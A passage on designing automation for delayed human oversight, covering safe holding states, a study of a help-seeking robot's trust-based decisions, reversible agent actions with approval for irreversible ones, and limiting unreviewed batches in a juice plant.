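Some delays remain whatever the display shows, but designers can try to make the wait less harmful. One option is a safe holding state, in which the automation can stay without doing damage until someone has time to deal with it. Pasteurisation plants commonly have a valve that does this by sending the product back for reheating if it leaves the heating section too cool. Reheating uses more energy and reduces output, but nobody has to react within seconds. Not every process has such a state. A car that stops in a motorway lane, for example, creates a new danger.

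Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a simulated robot that could ask for help while collecting items from shelves. People supervised it while keeping a cursor on a moving ball. The robot stayed still after asking for help, so they could finish with the ball first. The team earned 3 points when the robot collected an item alone, 1 point when it asked for help, and none when the person interrupted an attempt. The team lost 4 points when the robot failed.

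On difficult items the robot succeeded 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than asking for help. But asking was better if the chance of an interruption was above 20%. In the fitted model, that chance is about 13% for a person doing well at the ball task when their trust is 7 out of 10, and 25% when it is 3. This is roughly why the robot asked for help with difficult items when it estimated that trust was low, although its full calculation also included the ball task and the next few items.

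Five people tried both this robot and another that never asked for help. The median score was 65.75 with this robot and 57 with the other, and there were 16 interruptions in total, compared with 23 with the other. Five people are too few to settle the question.

A drawback of the rule is that the robot attempts difficult items when trust is high, although it fails just as often then and the person is less likely to step in. That is reasonable if a failure loses 4 points. If it lost 6, an uninterrupted attempt would earn only 0.75 points on average, and the robot would do better to ask for help with every difficult item.

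When automation can't stop, designers can often make its actions reversible. A coding agent can leave an email as a draft or work on a copy of the software, so that an error discovered late only wastes work. If 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, asking for approval of only those would mean eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for people to read properly. Recognising those actions is hard, however, because they can look routine. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, went through an ordinary web form.

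Designers can also limit how far automation proceeds before someone reviews its work, which reduces the damage from a fault but can slow production. Suppose the juice plant's controller again starts a batch every 5 minutes and gets laboratory results after 30, but may have no more than three batches awaiting results. It starts three batches and then waits for the first result. A breakdown spoils three batches instead of six, but the plant makes only 6 batches an hour instead of 12.

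If the controller breaks down once every 200 hours, the plant gives up 1,200 batches to save three. The limit is worthwhile only if a spoiled batch does at least 400 times as much harm as a batch the plant never makes, which might be true if the juice could make customers ill. Even then, the plant could instead keep each batch in a tank until its result arrives. It would need room for six batches and would still lose all six in a breakdown, but it could keep making 12 an hour, and the laboratory would test every batch before anyone drank it.
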